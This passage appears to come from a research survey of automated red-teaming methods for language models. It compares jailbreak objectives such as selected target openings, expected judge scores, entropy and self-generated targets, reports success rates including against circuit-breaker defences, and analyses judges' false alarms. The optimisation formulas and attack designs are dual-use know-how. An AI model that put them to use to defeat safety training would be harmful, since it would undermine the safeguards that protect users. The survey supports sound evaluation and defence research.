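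In two of the runs, variety rose by 41% and 66% before it fell, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that variety was increasing. Part of the fall may come from longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the attacker kept 68% to 72% of its original variety.

Two differences could explain why Active Attacks avoided this narrowing. Yun and colleagues reset their attacker after each retraining, while Tava's continued from where it was. Tava's target model also seems to have learned too little to make the old attacks fail. The attacker's median success rate against the current version of the target rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so there was little pressure on it to find different attacks. But Tava did not run the experiment with a fixed target model or a different reward,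 and decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results. The runs show that attacks can become less varied while the target adapts, but they don't identify the cause.

The two studies also measure different things. An attacker could cover six categories of harm with one trick, or use many tricks within a single category.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tried to build variety into the attacker's instructions. Each of the 36,220 instructions in the training set named a goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. A judge model scored the answers using five yes-or-no questions written for each goal. Training raised the average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on new ones.

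Even so, the successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks, so success and variety don't always conflict. The researchers then added a reward for differing from a fixed set of earlier attacks. This increased both variety and success on new goals in one set-up, but in another, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. Novelty rewards are evidently still hard to tune, even when the instructions supply much of the variety.

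### An exact string or a written rubric

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train attackers, called investigators, with either single-target or set-valued aims. In string mode, an investigator receives an exact text and must write a prompt that makes the target model produce it. In rubric mode, it receives a written criterion, for example that the answer supports a particular misconception, and any answer that a judge model accepts counts as a success.

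The researchers first give the target model ordinary prompts, record its answers, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the answer. They then have the investigator write several prompts for each text and train it to prefer those that make the target model more likely to produce that text. On its own, this second step leads to mode collapse, and some investigators mainly learn to ask the target model to repeat the text.

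To find other strategies, they train a series of investigators and penalise each for prompts that the earlier ones would have written:

reward = log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here y is the desired text, x is the prompt, and q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would write x for that text. In one experiment, λ was 0.5. Suppose q is one in a hundred for a familiar prompt and one in a million for a new one. With that λ, the new prompt gets the higher reward unless it makes the text more than 100 times less likely than the familiar one does. Later investigators learned, among other things, to write an opening that the text would naturally continue.

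The penalty improved the best prompts, although it made the average prompt worse. On passages of ordinary text, a mixture of four investigators had a lower average log-probability score than the first investigator alone (−1.15 against −0.92). When the researchers kept only the best of several prompts for each passage, the mixture scored higher (−0.53 against −0.62). Variety can therefore help even a tester who needs only one working prompt.

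With 25 tries per item, string mode made Llama-3.1-8B produce 98.8% of 574 harmful strings word for word. Rubric mode succeeded on 85.2% of 3,600 criteria about misconceptions and 80.7% of 3,804 about aberrant behaviour, taken from a psychiatric manual. These rates don't show which aim is better, because the tasks are different.

The design of rubric mode is more informative. One model first proposes an answer that satisfies the rubric, and an investigator then looks for a prompt that produces that exact answer. Prompts aren't scored by the total probability of all acceptable answers. An investigator that Li and colleagues trained directly on the judge's verdicts did much worse. This result supports using a fixed target inside the search, as long as the wider criterion chooses the target. It also fits Xu and colleagues' proof that a search for expected harm amounts to a search for fixed targets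 that change as the prompt does.

Penalising old strategies barely increased the number of failures found with the same number of tries. It raised success on misconceptions from 83.7% to 85.2% and left success on aberrant behaviour almost unchanged, at 80.6% and 80.7%. Pooling three investigators raised success on misconceptions to 93%, but with 75 tries instead of 25. On 50 harmful requests with an affirmative prefix as the target, the first investigator and the full mixture both succeeded 98% of the time, but the mixture's prompts were far more varied, with an entropy of 2.08 compared with 0.30.

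### Trade-offs when a policy defines harm

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) drop both the fixed strings and the lists of requests. They define harm with 14 written policies, each covering a broad category such as privacy or hate, and count any answer that violates the policy as a failure. They argue that no list of examples can include every risk, and that a model trained to refuse the listed examples may only have memorised them.

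Their attacker, Gemma-3-27B, first writes thousands of prompts given only the policy. The researchers then train it to prefer prompts that worked over prompts that didn't. To encourage variety, they start with 5,000 successful prompts per policy and repeatedly delete one of the two most similar until 2,000 remain. To encourage realism, they add pairs of successful prompts in which the preferred one looks more like what a real user would write.

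The table compares attackers on Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt counted as successful only if a judge found all five sampled answers unsafe, and a policy counted as covered if more than 10% of the prompts for it succeeded. The last column measures realism by comparing how predictable real users' prompts and the attacker's prompts are to a model trained on real ones, with higher numbers being more realistic.

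| Training examples | Policies covered | Average success rate | Distinct topics per policy | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Random successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Varied successes | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Random successes and realistic pairs | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Varied successes and realistic pairs | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

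Ordinary training more than doubled the success rate but reduced the number of topics, a mild form of mode collapse. Selecting varied examples nearly doubled the number of topics, but it lowered the success rate by about four points and found failures under one fewer policy. That trade-off looks good for a developer who wants training data, but less so for one who needs to find at least some failures under every policy. Gains in realism came with similar losses. The attacker in the last row beat the untrained one on every measure but was not the best of the trained attackers on any.

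The comparison with the untrained attacker may exaggerate the trained attackers' advantage in variety. The researchers count topics among 1,000 successful prompts for each policy, or among all the successes if there are fewer, so an attacker that rarely succeeds has fewer prompts to count topics from. This matters less when comparing random and varied examples, where the success rates are close.

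Hu and colleagues also alternated between training the target model to refuse the attacks and retraining the attacker on fresh successes. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, but the number of topics it covered had fallen only from 321 to 306. Tava's attacker was rewarded only for success, with no selection of varied examples, and it lost more than a third of its variety over a longer contest.

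## Does a wider target find more failures for the same effort?

Testing whether a wider target helps requires changing only the target while keeping the search method, computing budget, judge and number of tries per request constant. None of the main published comparisons does all of this. They provide strong evidence that a well-chosen target beats the standard affirmative prefix, but it is much less clear whether a wide target beats a well-chosen narrow one.

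### One good opening or four

The cleanest evidence comes from AdvPrefix (Zhu et al., December 2024), which kept GCG as the search method and changed only the target openings, replacing the standard prefix with one better opening and then with four. Comparing the two results separates the gain from a better target from the gain from more targets.

They choose openings by two criteria. Once the model has produced the opening, it should often go on to give a complete and on-topic harmful answer. The opening should also be fairly likely before the search begins, because the search can then reach it more easily. To estimate how often an opening leads to harm, Zhu and colleagues write it into the start of the model's answer, let the model finish the answer 25 times, and have a judge count the harmful results. Long openings tend to lead to harm more often but are less likely, so the researchers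 combine the two measurements:

score(y) = 20 log s(y) + log p(y | x₀)

Here s(y) is the share of finished answers that the judge labels harmful, and x₀ is the request with its suffix before any optimisation. With a weight of 20, an opening that leads to harmful answers twice as often as another scores higher unless it is more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times less likely.

The candidate openings come from language models with their safety training removed. In the four-opening version, GCG minimises the log-sum loss over four of the selected openings. The table shows success rates on 50 requests after 1,000 rounds with a 20-token suffix, with the rates for a 40-token suffix in brackets.

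| Target model | Standard prefix | One selected opening | Four selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% (26.1%) | 24.0% (38.6%) | 26.0% (37.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% (16.4%) | 54.6% (69.7%) | 54.0% (70.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% (16.5%) | 45.0% (53.5%) | 60.0% (61.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% (9.5%) | 42.0% (51.0%) | 40.0% (53.3%) |

With the short suffix, choosing a better opening raised the average success rate from 13% to 41%, and using four openings raised it to 45%. With the long suffix, the corresponding averages were 17%, 53% and 55%. Using four openings instead of the better single one changed the success rate by −2 to 15 points with the short suffix. One request changes the rate by two points in a single run, so only the gain on Llama-3.1 stands out, and it fell by half with the long suffix. Alternative openings may help less when the search is stronger.

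The failed attacks help explain why the choice of opening matters so much. On Llama-3, outright refusals fell from 45.6% to 23.7% with one selected opening and the short suffix, because GCG could reach the new target more often. On Gemma-2, refusals rose, but off-topic and unrealistic answers fell from 67.8% to 35.0%.

This tests only a slightly wider target, though. Four openings are a tiny sample of the ways to begin a harmful answer, and the selected ones may be nearly identical. Two acceptable openings that Zhu and colleagues give as an example differ by one word. However, they score all the openings in a single pass through the model, so even a small gain takes little extra computation.

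Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the openings and count the successes, which could inflate the gain from selection. They checked this with three other judges, using a version of GCG that writes the whole prompt instead of a suffix. On Llama-3, the gain from one selected opening was 65 points with their own judge and between 44 and 70 with the others. But on Llama-3.1, the gain was only 6 points with one judge. They did not repeat the check for four openings.

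Selecting the openings also takes computing time, which the success rates don't include. Geisler and colleagues later ran the published code, and selection took about five minutes per request on two GPUs. One ordinary GCG round took them 1.3 seconds on the same type of GPU, so selection used as much GPU time as roughly 460 rounds. A tester who attacks the same model repeatedly can save the openings, so selection only has to run once.

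### Rewarding whatever the judge calls harmful

Geisler and colleagues widen the target much further, by using the expected judge score as the objective. They estimate it in each round from up to four answers:

- a supplied text, normally the affirmative prefix, which the target model extends to 128 tokens;
- the model's most likely answer to the current prompt;
- one random answer to the same prompt;
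- the best harmful answer found so far, once there is one.

The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The search then compares each score with the average of the others, a method called a leave-one-out baseline. It tries to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer had the same score, the differences would all be zero and the search would have no direction, so the researchers add an imaginary answer with a score of 0.1 to each average. With K real answers, the weight on answer i is:

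wᵢ = rᵢ − (0.1 + sum of the other scores) / K

They also give the supplied text a score of at least 0.5, even if the judge scores it lower. The table shows the formula applied to invented scores, first at the start of an attack and then after the model has given one harmful answer.

| Answer | Score at the start | Weight | Score later | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | 0.50 | +0.47 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
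| Most likely answer | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Random answer | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Earlier harmful answer | none yet | none | 0.90 | +0.75 |

The attack therefore begins as a fixed-target search that also pushes the model away from its current refusals. Once the model produces a harmful answer of its own, that answer becomes the main target. Geisler and colleagues trace one attack on Llama 3 in which the randomly sampled answer was harmful by round 7 and the most likely answer by round 17.

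The tests used 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judge model, and ran 500 rounds per request. The new objective raised ordinary GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. Adding it to Projected Gradient Descent, which adjusts every token of the suffix at once in a continuous form, brought smaller gains on the two Llama models, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

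Random sampling contributed little to these gains. On Llama 3, adding a random answer to the fixed target left the success rate almost unchanged, at 36%. Adding the earlier harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the most likely answer raised it to 73%. The final test scored only the model's most likely answer, so part of the last gain may come from optimising the same answer that was scored.

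### The circuit-breaker result

The best-known result from this work is a rise in attack success from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 50% comes from a different setup. Geisler and colleagues supplied harmful answers from successful attacks on the undefended Llama 3, and counted only the requests on which such an attack had worked. With the same affirmative prefix supplied in both cases, success rose from 2% to 23%. If the requests counted for the 50% figure were the 73% from the main experiment, the attack succeeded on about 37% of the full set.

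A better comparison crosses the two objectives with two supplied texts, the standard prefix and an opening selected by AdvPrefix.

| Target model | Supplied text | Fixed-target objective | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Standard prefix | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 | Selected opening | 70% | 81% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Standard prefix | 2% | 23% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Selected opening | 14% | 48% |

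On ordinary Llama 3, a better opening achieved nearly as much as the wider objective, and using both raised the success rate only 11 points above the better opening alone. But with circuit breakers, the fixed-target objective succeeded on only 14% of requests even with a good opening, while using the judge's scores raised the rate to 48%. This is the best evidence in these studies that a wide objective can find failures that a well-chosen fixed target misses.

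The wider objective also makes each round slower. An ordinary GCG round took 1.3 seconds on Llama 3, and a round with the new objective took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds. Most of the difference comes from evaluating 512 candidate prompts on answers of up to 128 tokens instead of a prefix of about 26. In the running-time experiment, the average round took 9.4 times as long, so 500 rounds would take about as long as 4,700 ordinary ones. The researchers therefore gave ordinary GCG 5,000 rounds on 50 requests. Their method still did better for most running times on Llama 3, as scored by the judge that had guided it.

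In the GCG experiments, the same HarmBench judge guided the search and graded the results, which is a reason for caution. The Projected Gradient Descent experiments used a smaller judge during the search, so comparing its results with those of an independent judge shows how much the attack overfits. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the judge-guided attack had a success rate of 96% under the search judge and 70% under the independent judge. For the fixed target, the rates were 66% and 58%. The judge-guided attack had partly overfit to the search judge, but it still outperformed the fixed target under the independent one.

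### A second test with a different judge

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested the same objective again in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found much smaller gains. The two studies share a senior author. Beyer's team ran ordinary GCG and Geisler and colleagues' version for 250 rounds each on 100 HarmBench requests, and graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge designed to produce few false alarms. They recorded whether a single answer was harmful and whether any of 50 was.

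| Target model | One answer: GCG, wider objective | Any of 50 answers: GCG, wider objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25%, 37% | 73%, 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32%, 37% | 65%, 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3%, 4% | 12%, 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 6%, 12% | 37%, 54% |

The wider objective did better in every comparison, but it used about four times as much computation per round. Against circuit breakers, its gain fell from 21 points in the earlier test to one point in the new test. The new test used half as many rounds, different requests and a different judge, and any of these could explain the drop. The earlier gain may therefore be real but depend heavily on the set-up.

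Beyer and colleagues also found that, on most models, both versions of GCG reduced refusals, but the remaining answers were no more likely to be harmful than before. This is surprising for the objective that rewards harm directly, though expected for the affirmative prefix, which rewards only a compliant opening. The researchers first suspected that the mismatch between the two judges was the cause, but the pattern was similar when StrongREJECT guided the search.

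Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The fixed-target search succeeded on 65% of requests to Llama 3.1 in this comparison, but on 79% in another experiment in the same paper that appears to use the same settings.

### Spending the budget on more answers

Drawing more answers took much less computation to find failures than widening the objective. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG round takes as much computation as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens each. Drawing fifty answers therefore takes a little over half a round's computation, and on Llama 3.1 it raised GCG's success rate from 32% to 65%. The wider objective quadrupled the computation for every round and raised the success rate by five points.

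These are gains on different measures. A prompt that produces one harmful answer in 50 passes the second test, but it may be far from the failure region if the threshold is one half. Counting such rare failures can change which model looks safer. GCG succeeded less often on Gemma 3 1B than on Llama 3.1 with one answer, but more often with 50.

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 answers that the judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and they agreed with it on 59% of single answers and 54% of cases where only one of many had been flagged. Correcting for these errors lowered the single-answer rate for GCG on Llama 3.1 from 32% to 25%, but the 50-answer rate fell only from 65% to 62%, because most successful prompts had several flagged answers.

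Beyer and colleagues then compared plans that used the same amount of computation. With computation held equal, extra sampling raised success by up to 37 points. They also looked for the plans that needed the least computation to match the harm found by a full optimisation run with one answer at the end. These plans drew 100 to 200 answers and optimised the prompt much less, in some cases using about a hundredth of the computation. A wider objective that samples answers during the search should therefore have to beat a fixed target with the same amount of sampling, but most published comparisons leave out that baseline.

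### An objective without a target or a judge

The same researchers propose an objective suited to repeated sampling. It rewards a prompt for making the first word of the answer unpredictable, measured by entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(t | x) log p(t | x), summed over the allowed first tokens t

An aligned model usually begins its answer to a harmful request with one of a few refusal phrases. A prompt that raises the entropy of the model's output makes other beginnings more likely, and some of them may lead to harmful answers. Allowing only certain tokens keeps the search from favouring control tokens, such as the one that ends an answer.

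Suppose a model can begin its answer with one of four tokens. The first has a probability of 97% and always leads to a refusal. Each of the other three has a probability of 1% and leads to a harmful answer one time in five. The chance that a single answer is harmful is then 0.6%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 is 26%. If the search makes all four tokens equally likely, the chance for a single answer rises to 15%, so a tester who looked at only one would still usually see nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 rises to over 99.9%.

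This objective removes the bias towards one opening, but it isn't strictly set-valued, because it doesn't define a set of accepted answers and nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer is harmful. The table compares it with the affirmative prefix, using GCG for both.

| Target model | 5 rounds, 50 answers: prefix, entropy | 250 rounds, 50 answers: prefix, entropy | 250 rounds, 1 answer: prefix, entropy |
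|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44%, 56% | 87%, 79% | 20%, 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46%, 64% | 79%, 84% | 37%, 29% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7%, 3% | 11%, 7% | 2%, 1% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4%, 5% | 52%, 55% | 4%, 1% |

Raising entropy helped most on the two ordinary models when the search was very short. On Llama 3.1, 50 answers to the unaltered requests gave a success rate of 46%. Five rounds of aiming at the prefix added nothing to that, while five rounds of raising entropy added 18 points. After 250 rounds, neither objective was consistently ahead with 50 answers, but with one answer the prefix was ahead on every model. Raising entropy was worse against circuit breakers throughout. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and switching to the prefix later, but they did not test that combination.

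Raising the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for the entropy objective. It makes every token more random, so the answers soon become incoherent, whereas the entropy objective leaves the rest of the answer alone. Even 1,000 answers to each unaltered request exposed failures on only about two thirds of requests to Llama 3.1, fewer than the optimised prompts exposed with 50.

### Editing the model's own answer

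Two other attacks by overlapping teams, both first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, take their targets from the attacked model's own answers. In effect, they implement the changing targets in Xu and colleagues' proof.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, aim for any answer that a safety classifier calls unsafe. A classifier's verdict on finished text gives no gradient for the prompt, so each round has two stages:

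1. The target model answers the current prompt. The attack converts the answer into continuous numbers and adjusts them until the classifier calls the result unsafe, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original meaning.
2. The attack translates that adjustment into the target model's own vocabulary, and changes the suffix so that the model's output moves towards the adjusted answer.

The next round starts from the new answer. Each round therefore has a particular target, though never a text that somebody wrote in advance. The objective also scores one answer per prompt instead of the total probability of a harmful answer, F(x). Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two stages in turn solves the original problem, but only if text is continuous and the first stage finds the most unsafe answer that some allowed prompt can produce. In practice, the penalty discourages answers that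 the model may be unable to produce but doesn't rule them out.

They report an average success rate of 96.8% after 100 rounds, on 100 requests to each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The next table averages their results over the five models and two judges. COLD-Attack, a baseline, searches over a continuous version of the suffix, then converts it to tokens.

| Attack | Success after 100 rounds | Success with default settings | Hours for 100 rounds on Llama 3 |
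|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 26.0% | 40.8% | 42.8 |
| COLD-Attack | 48.5% | 54.2% | 2.7 |
| AdvPrefix | 27.8% | 73.8% | 45.6 |
| NonTextual Target Attack | 96.8% | Not applicable | 4.8 |

A limit of 100 rounds suits some methods better than others. With its default settings, AdvPrefix reached 73.8% and trailed the new attack by 23 percentage points instead of 69. The same figures support Zhu and colleagues' main finding only under the usual budgets, where selecting better openings gave a large advantage over ordinary GCG. The advantage almost disappeared when both methods stopped after 100 rounds.

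The GCG baseline may have been even weaker. Huang and colleagues list a batch size of 16 for it. If that is the number of substitutions tried per round, rather than a setting to save memory, the baseline tested 1,600 prompts per request, compared with 256,000 in the original method.

The new attack compares better on running time. On Llama 3, it took 4.8 hours and succeeded 96.0% of the time, while COLD-Attack took 8.1 hours for 300 rounds and succeeded 52.5% of the time. GCG was far slower than either.

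Part of that lead could still come from the stopping rule. After each round, the new attack generates an answer and stops if the classifier labels it unsafe, so it gets up to 100 tries. By default, GCG and AdvPrefix stop as soon as an answer contains no refusal phrase, even if the answer is harmless.

The lead also depends on the judge. One of the two judges behind the 96.8% figure is the classifier that guides the attack by default. The other took no part in the search and gave similar rates. Three general-purpose models were stricter judges. On Llama 3, GPT-4o counted 82% of attacks as successful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The best competing method under each of these judges was 4 to 12 points behind. Most of those competitors don't aim at a fixed prefix, so removing the prefix doesn't guarantee a large advantage.

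Huang and colleagues did find more variety among the answers. On Qwen3-8B, self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, was 0.44 for their attack, 0.52 for AdvPrefix and 0.56 for GCG. Some of that difference is almost inevitable, because GCG is designed to make the answers begin the same way.

### Choosing the best of the model's answers

In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) choose a target instead of editing one. In each round, they draw 30 answers to the current prompt at a high temperature. If none is harmful enough, they draw more, up to 100. A scorer then picks the best answer by its harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and lack of refusal. The attack makes up to ten updates to raise the probability of that answer's first 20 tokens, then draws a fresh set. It also lengthens the suffix when progress stops.

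This keeps the fixed target's main advantage, a short text whose probability is easy to compute, while taking that text from the model's own output. But by the time a tester has found such a target, the model has already given a harmful answer to the current prompt. Further updates make this kind of answer more common, which matters for measuring reliability but not for discovering that the model can fail.

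With no limit on rounds, Xiu and colleagues succeeded on every request they tried against 40 open-weight models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Attacks took 13.68 rounds on average, but those on GPT-OSS-20B averaged 65, and one request to another model took 926. Because the attack could continue until it succeeded, the number of rounds is more informative than the 100% success rate.

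For a direct comparison, they allowed every method 300 updates per request and tested four models. Their attack had an average success rate of 98.8%, compared with 53.2% for I-GCG, 47.0% for COLD-Attack, 29.0% for AdvPrefix and 25.5% for GCG. COLD-Attack is the most relevant baseline because their attack uses the same kind of optimiser by default. On Llama 3, COLD-Attack took 1.7 hours and succeeded on 35% of requests, while their attack took 3.7 hours and succeeded on all of them. The extra running time seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

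Several differences besides the wider target could affect the result. Over 30 rounds, the new attack can draw between 900 and 3,000 answers per request to look for targets, and it also changes the suffix length and the optimisation schedule. A version that changed only the target would separate its contribution from the others. Xiu and colleagues describe variants with GCG's optimiser and with the expected judge score, but the headline comparison combines all the changes.

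Xiu and colleagues' measure of success is also close to the measure that guides the search. It uses the same five qualities, with a weight of 0.4 on harmfulness and 0.15 on each of the others, and an answer passes if its total is at least 0.6. A completely harmless answer with full marks for the other four qualities would score exactly 0.6 and pass, though such answers may be rare because the attack favours harmful targets. They applied the same measure to every method, but an independent judge would have been a better test.

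### From small open models to large ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models with public weights. Zhu, Geisler, Beyer and their colleagues attacked models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues optimised their prompts on models of similar size. Xiu and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, including several released in 2026, so their test is the most current of the five.

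Their results suggest that larger models often take more rounds to attack. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 2 rounds for the smallest model to 56 for the 32-billion-parameter one. But Qwen3-32B needed only 11, fewer than some much smaller models. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how an attack would do on a model ten or a hundred times larger.

To attack a closed model, outsiders usually optimise a prompt on an open model and hope that it transfers. Huang and colleagues tested transfer with one query per request. Their prompts succeeded 35% of the time on Llama3-70B, 26% to 29% on DeepSeek-R1 and 20% to 21% on Grok-3, depending on the judge. The best suffix attack with a different objective reached 26%, 18% and 7% on the same models, under the judge that had guided the search. The new objective did better, but its success rate was far below the 96.8% it reached on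 the models used for optimisation. All three larger models were released before 2026.

Low transfer rates also don't show that a wide objective would fail on a large model if the tester had its weights and could search it directly. A target opening that is likely on one model may be unlikely on another, and a large model may never give a harmful answer that a small model gives easily. A developer has the weights of its own model, so it could run two searches on that model, one for a single selected opening and one for the expected judge score. Both would get the same computing time and the same number of sampled answers, and a judge that neither search had used would evaluate the results.

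## How many of the counted failures are real, and how many are unseen?

Even an independent judge makes mistakes, and they matter more when a search accepts many answers. A program can check for one exact string by comparing two texts, but when any harmful answer counts, a judge has to decide which answers are harmful. The search can then succeed by finding harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags.

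### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 50 of them produce a harmful answer. The judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 95% of the time, but the reported success rate is 9.25% when the true rate is 5%, and 51% of the reported failures are false. If a weaker model had given harmful answers to 500 attempts, the same judge would flag 475 answers, and only 25 of those flags would be false.

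Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags as harmful. A tester who knows TPR and FPR can solve for α. In the example, (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives α = 5%.

This correction fails if the search changes the judge's error rates. Suppose a wider search draws no more harmful answers but turns many flat refusals into vague, half-compliant replies, so the judge now wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. The reported rate then rises to 14%.

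*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with stored memories, reports a real case much like the example. Its judge checked for unsafe behaviour caused by the memories. A person reviewed 855 cases and found that the judge had caught all 81 real failures but had also wrongly flagged 80 other cases.

### Empty successes

Researchers had already traced many false alarms to one source by 2024. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They argue that many judges check only whether the model refused, when an attacker needs useful information. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, therefore scores an answer as

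score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, just as a refusal does.

The judges were tested against human ratings of 1,361 answers elicited by 17 attack methods. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The StrongREJECT judge had an average error of 0.01 and a rank correlation of 0.85. Souly and colleagues explain the gap by showing that attacks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so the model complies but answers badly.

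Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they compared three judges with their 800 hand-labelled answers. About 10% of attacks on Gemma-2 had really succeeded, but the judges' estimates ran as high as nearly 40%, so at least three quarters of the successes counted at that rate were false. None of the judges counted a direct refusal as a success. The errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, which Gemma-2 gave to almost all the attacks it resisted. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked with older models, whose answers were mostly either refusals or harmful.

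StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three, but Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off score to fit the same 800 answers. The HarmBench judge overestimated success on the newer models, though its average error in Souly and colleagues' test was only 0.01. A judge's accuracy on one set of models and attacks is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers attacked four models with five methods, including ordinary GCG and Geisler and colleagues' judge-guided version. People then labelled 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts fit its statement that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.) The labellers used a fairly broad definition of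 harmful, which included partial compliance even if the instructions would not have worked.

The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced sample, half harmful and half harmless. Most were between 50% and 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. One judge, JailJudge, was no better than chance at ranking harmful answers above harmless ones when the answers came from the judge-guided attack on Llama-3.1-8B. When they came from ordinary GCG, it ranked the harmful answer higher in 64% of pairs.

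"Coin flip" probably overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the test as harmful, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The researchers also didn't label answers that StrongREJECT had rated safe, so they could not measure how many harmful answers it missed. But success rates are calculated from the flagged answers, and the errors there were severe. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. It tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

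Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

The paper also reports that answers did not become more harmful as the attacks were optimised. Since people labelled only flagged answers, this means that the share of flagged answers that were harmful was no higher late in a search than early on. The number of harmful answers could still have risen if the search produced more flagged ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) offers some evidence for real gains. Human checks lowered the success rate of its judge-guided attack, but it still clearly outperformed the simpler method it builds on.

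That paper corrects success rates with a formula that takes account of repeated flags:

corrected rate = (1/B) Σ [1 − (1 − p)^K]

The sum runs over B requests, K is the number of flagged answers to each request, and p is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. With a precision of 22%, a request with one flagged answer counts as 0.22 of a success, and a request with ten counts as 0.92. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise recommends collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. But the formula assumes the judge's errors are independent. If a judge misreads every answer to a particular request in the same way, ten flags are hardly better evidence of a real failure than one. The judges' accuracy varied greatly from request to request.

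### Errors in both directions

Judges can overcount or undercount harmful answers, so a reported rate is not always an upper bound. In a check of 500 answers for *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending audio models, the judge wrongly flagged 43 harmless answers and missed 3 harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. But in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which compares models across languages and tenses, the judge missed 26 harmful answers out of 270 and wrongly flagged only 10, so the paper's success rates were too low.

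A judge can overstate one model's failure rate and understate another's in the same study. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the reported rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

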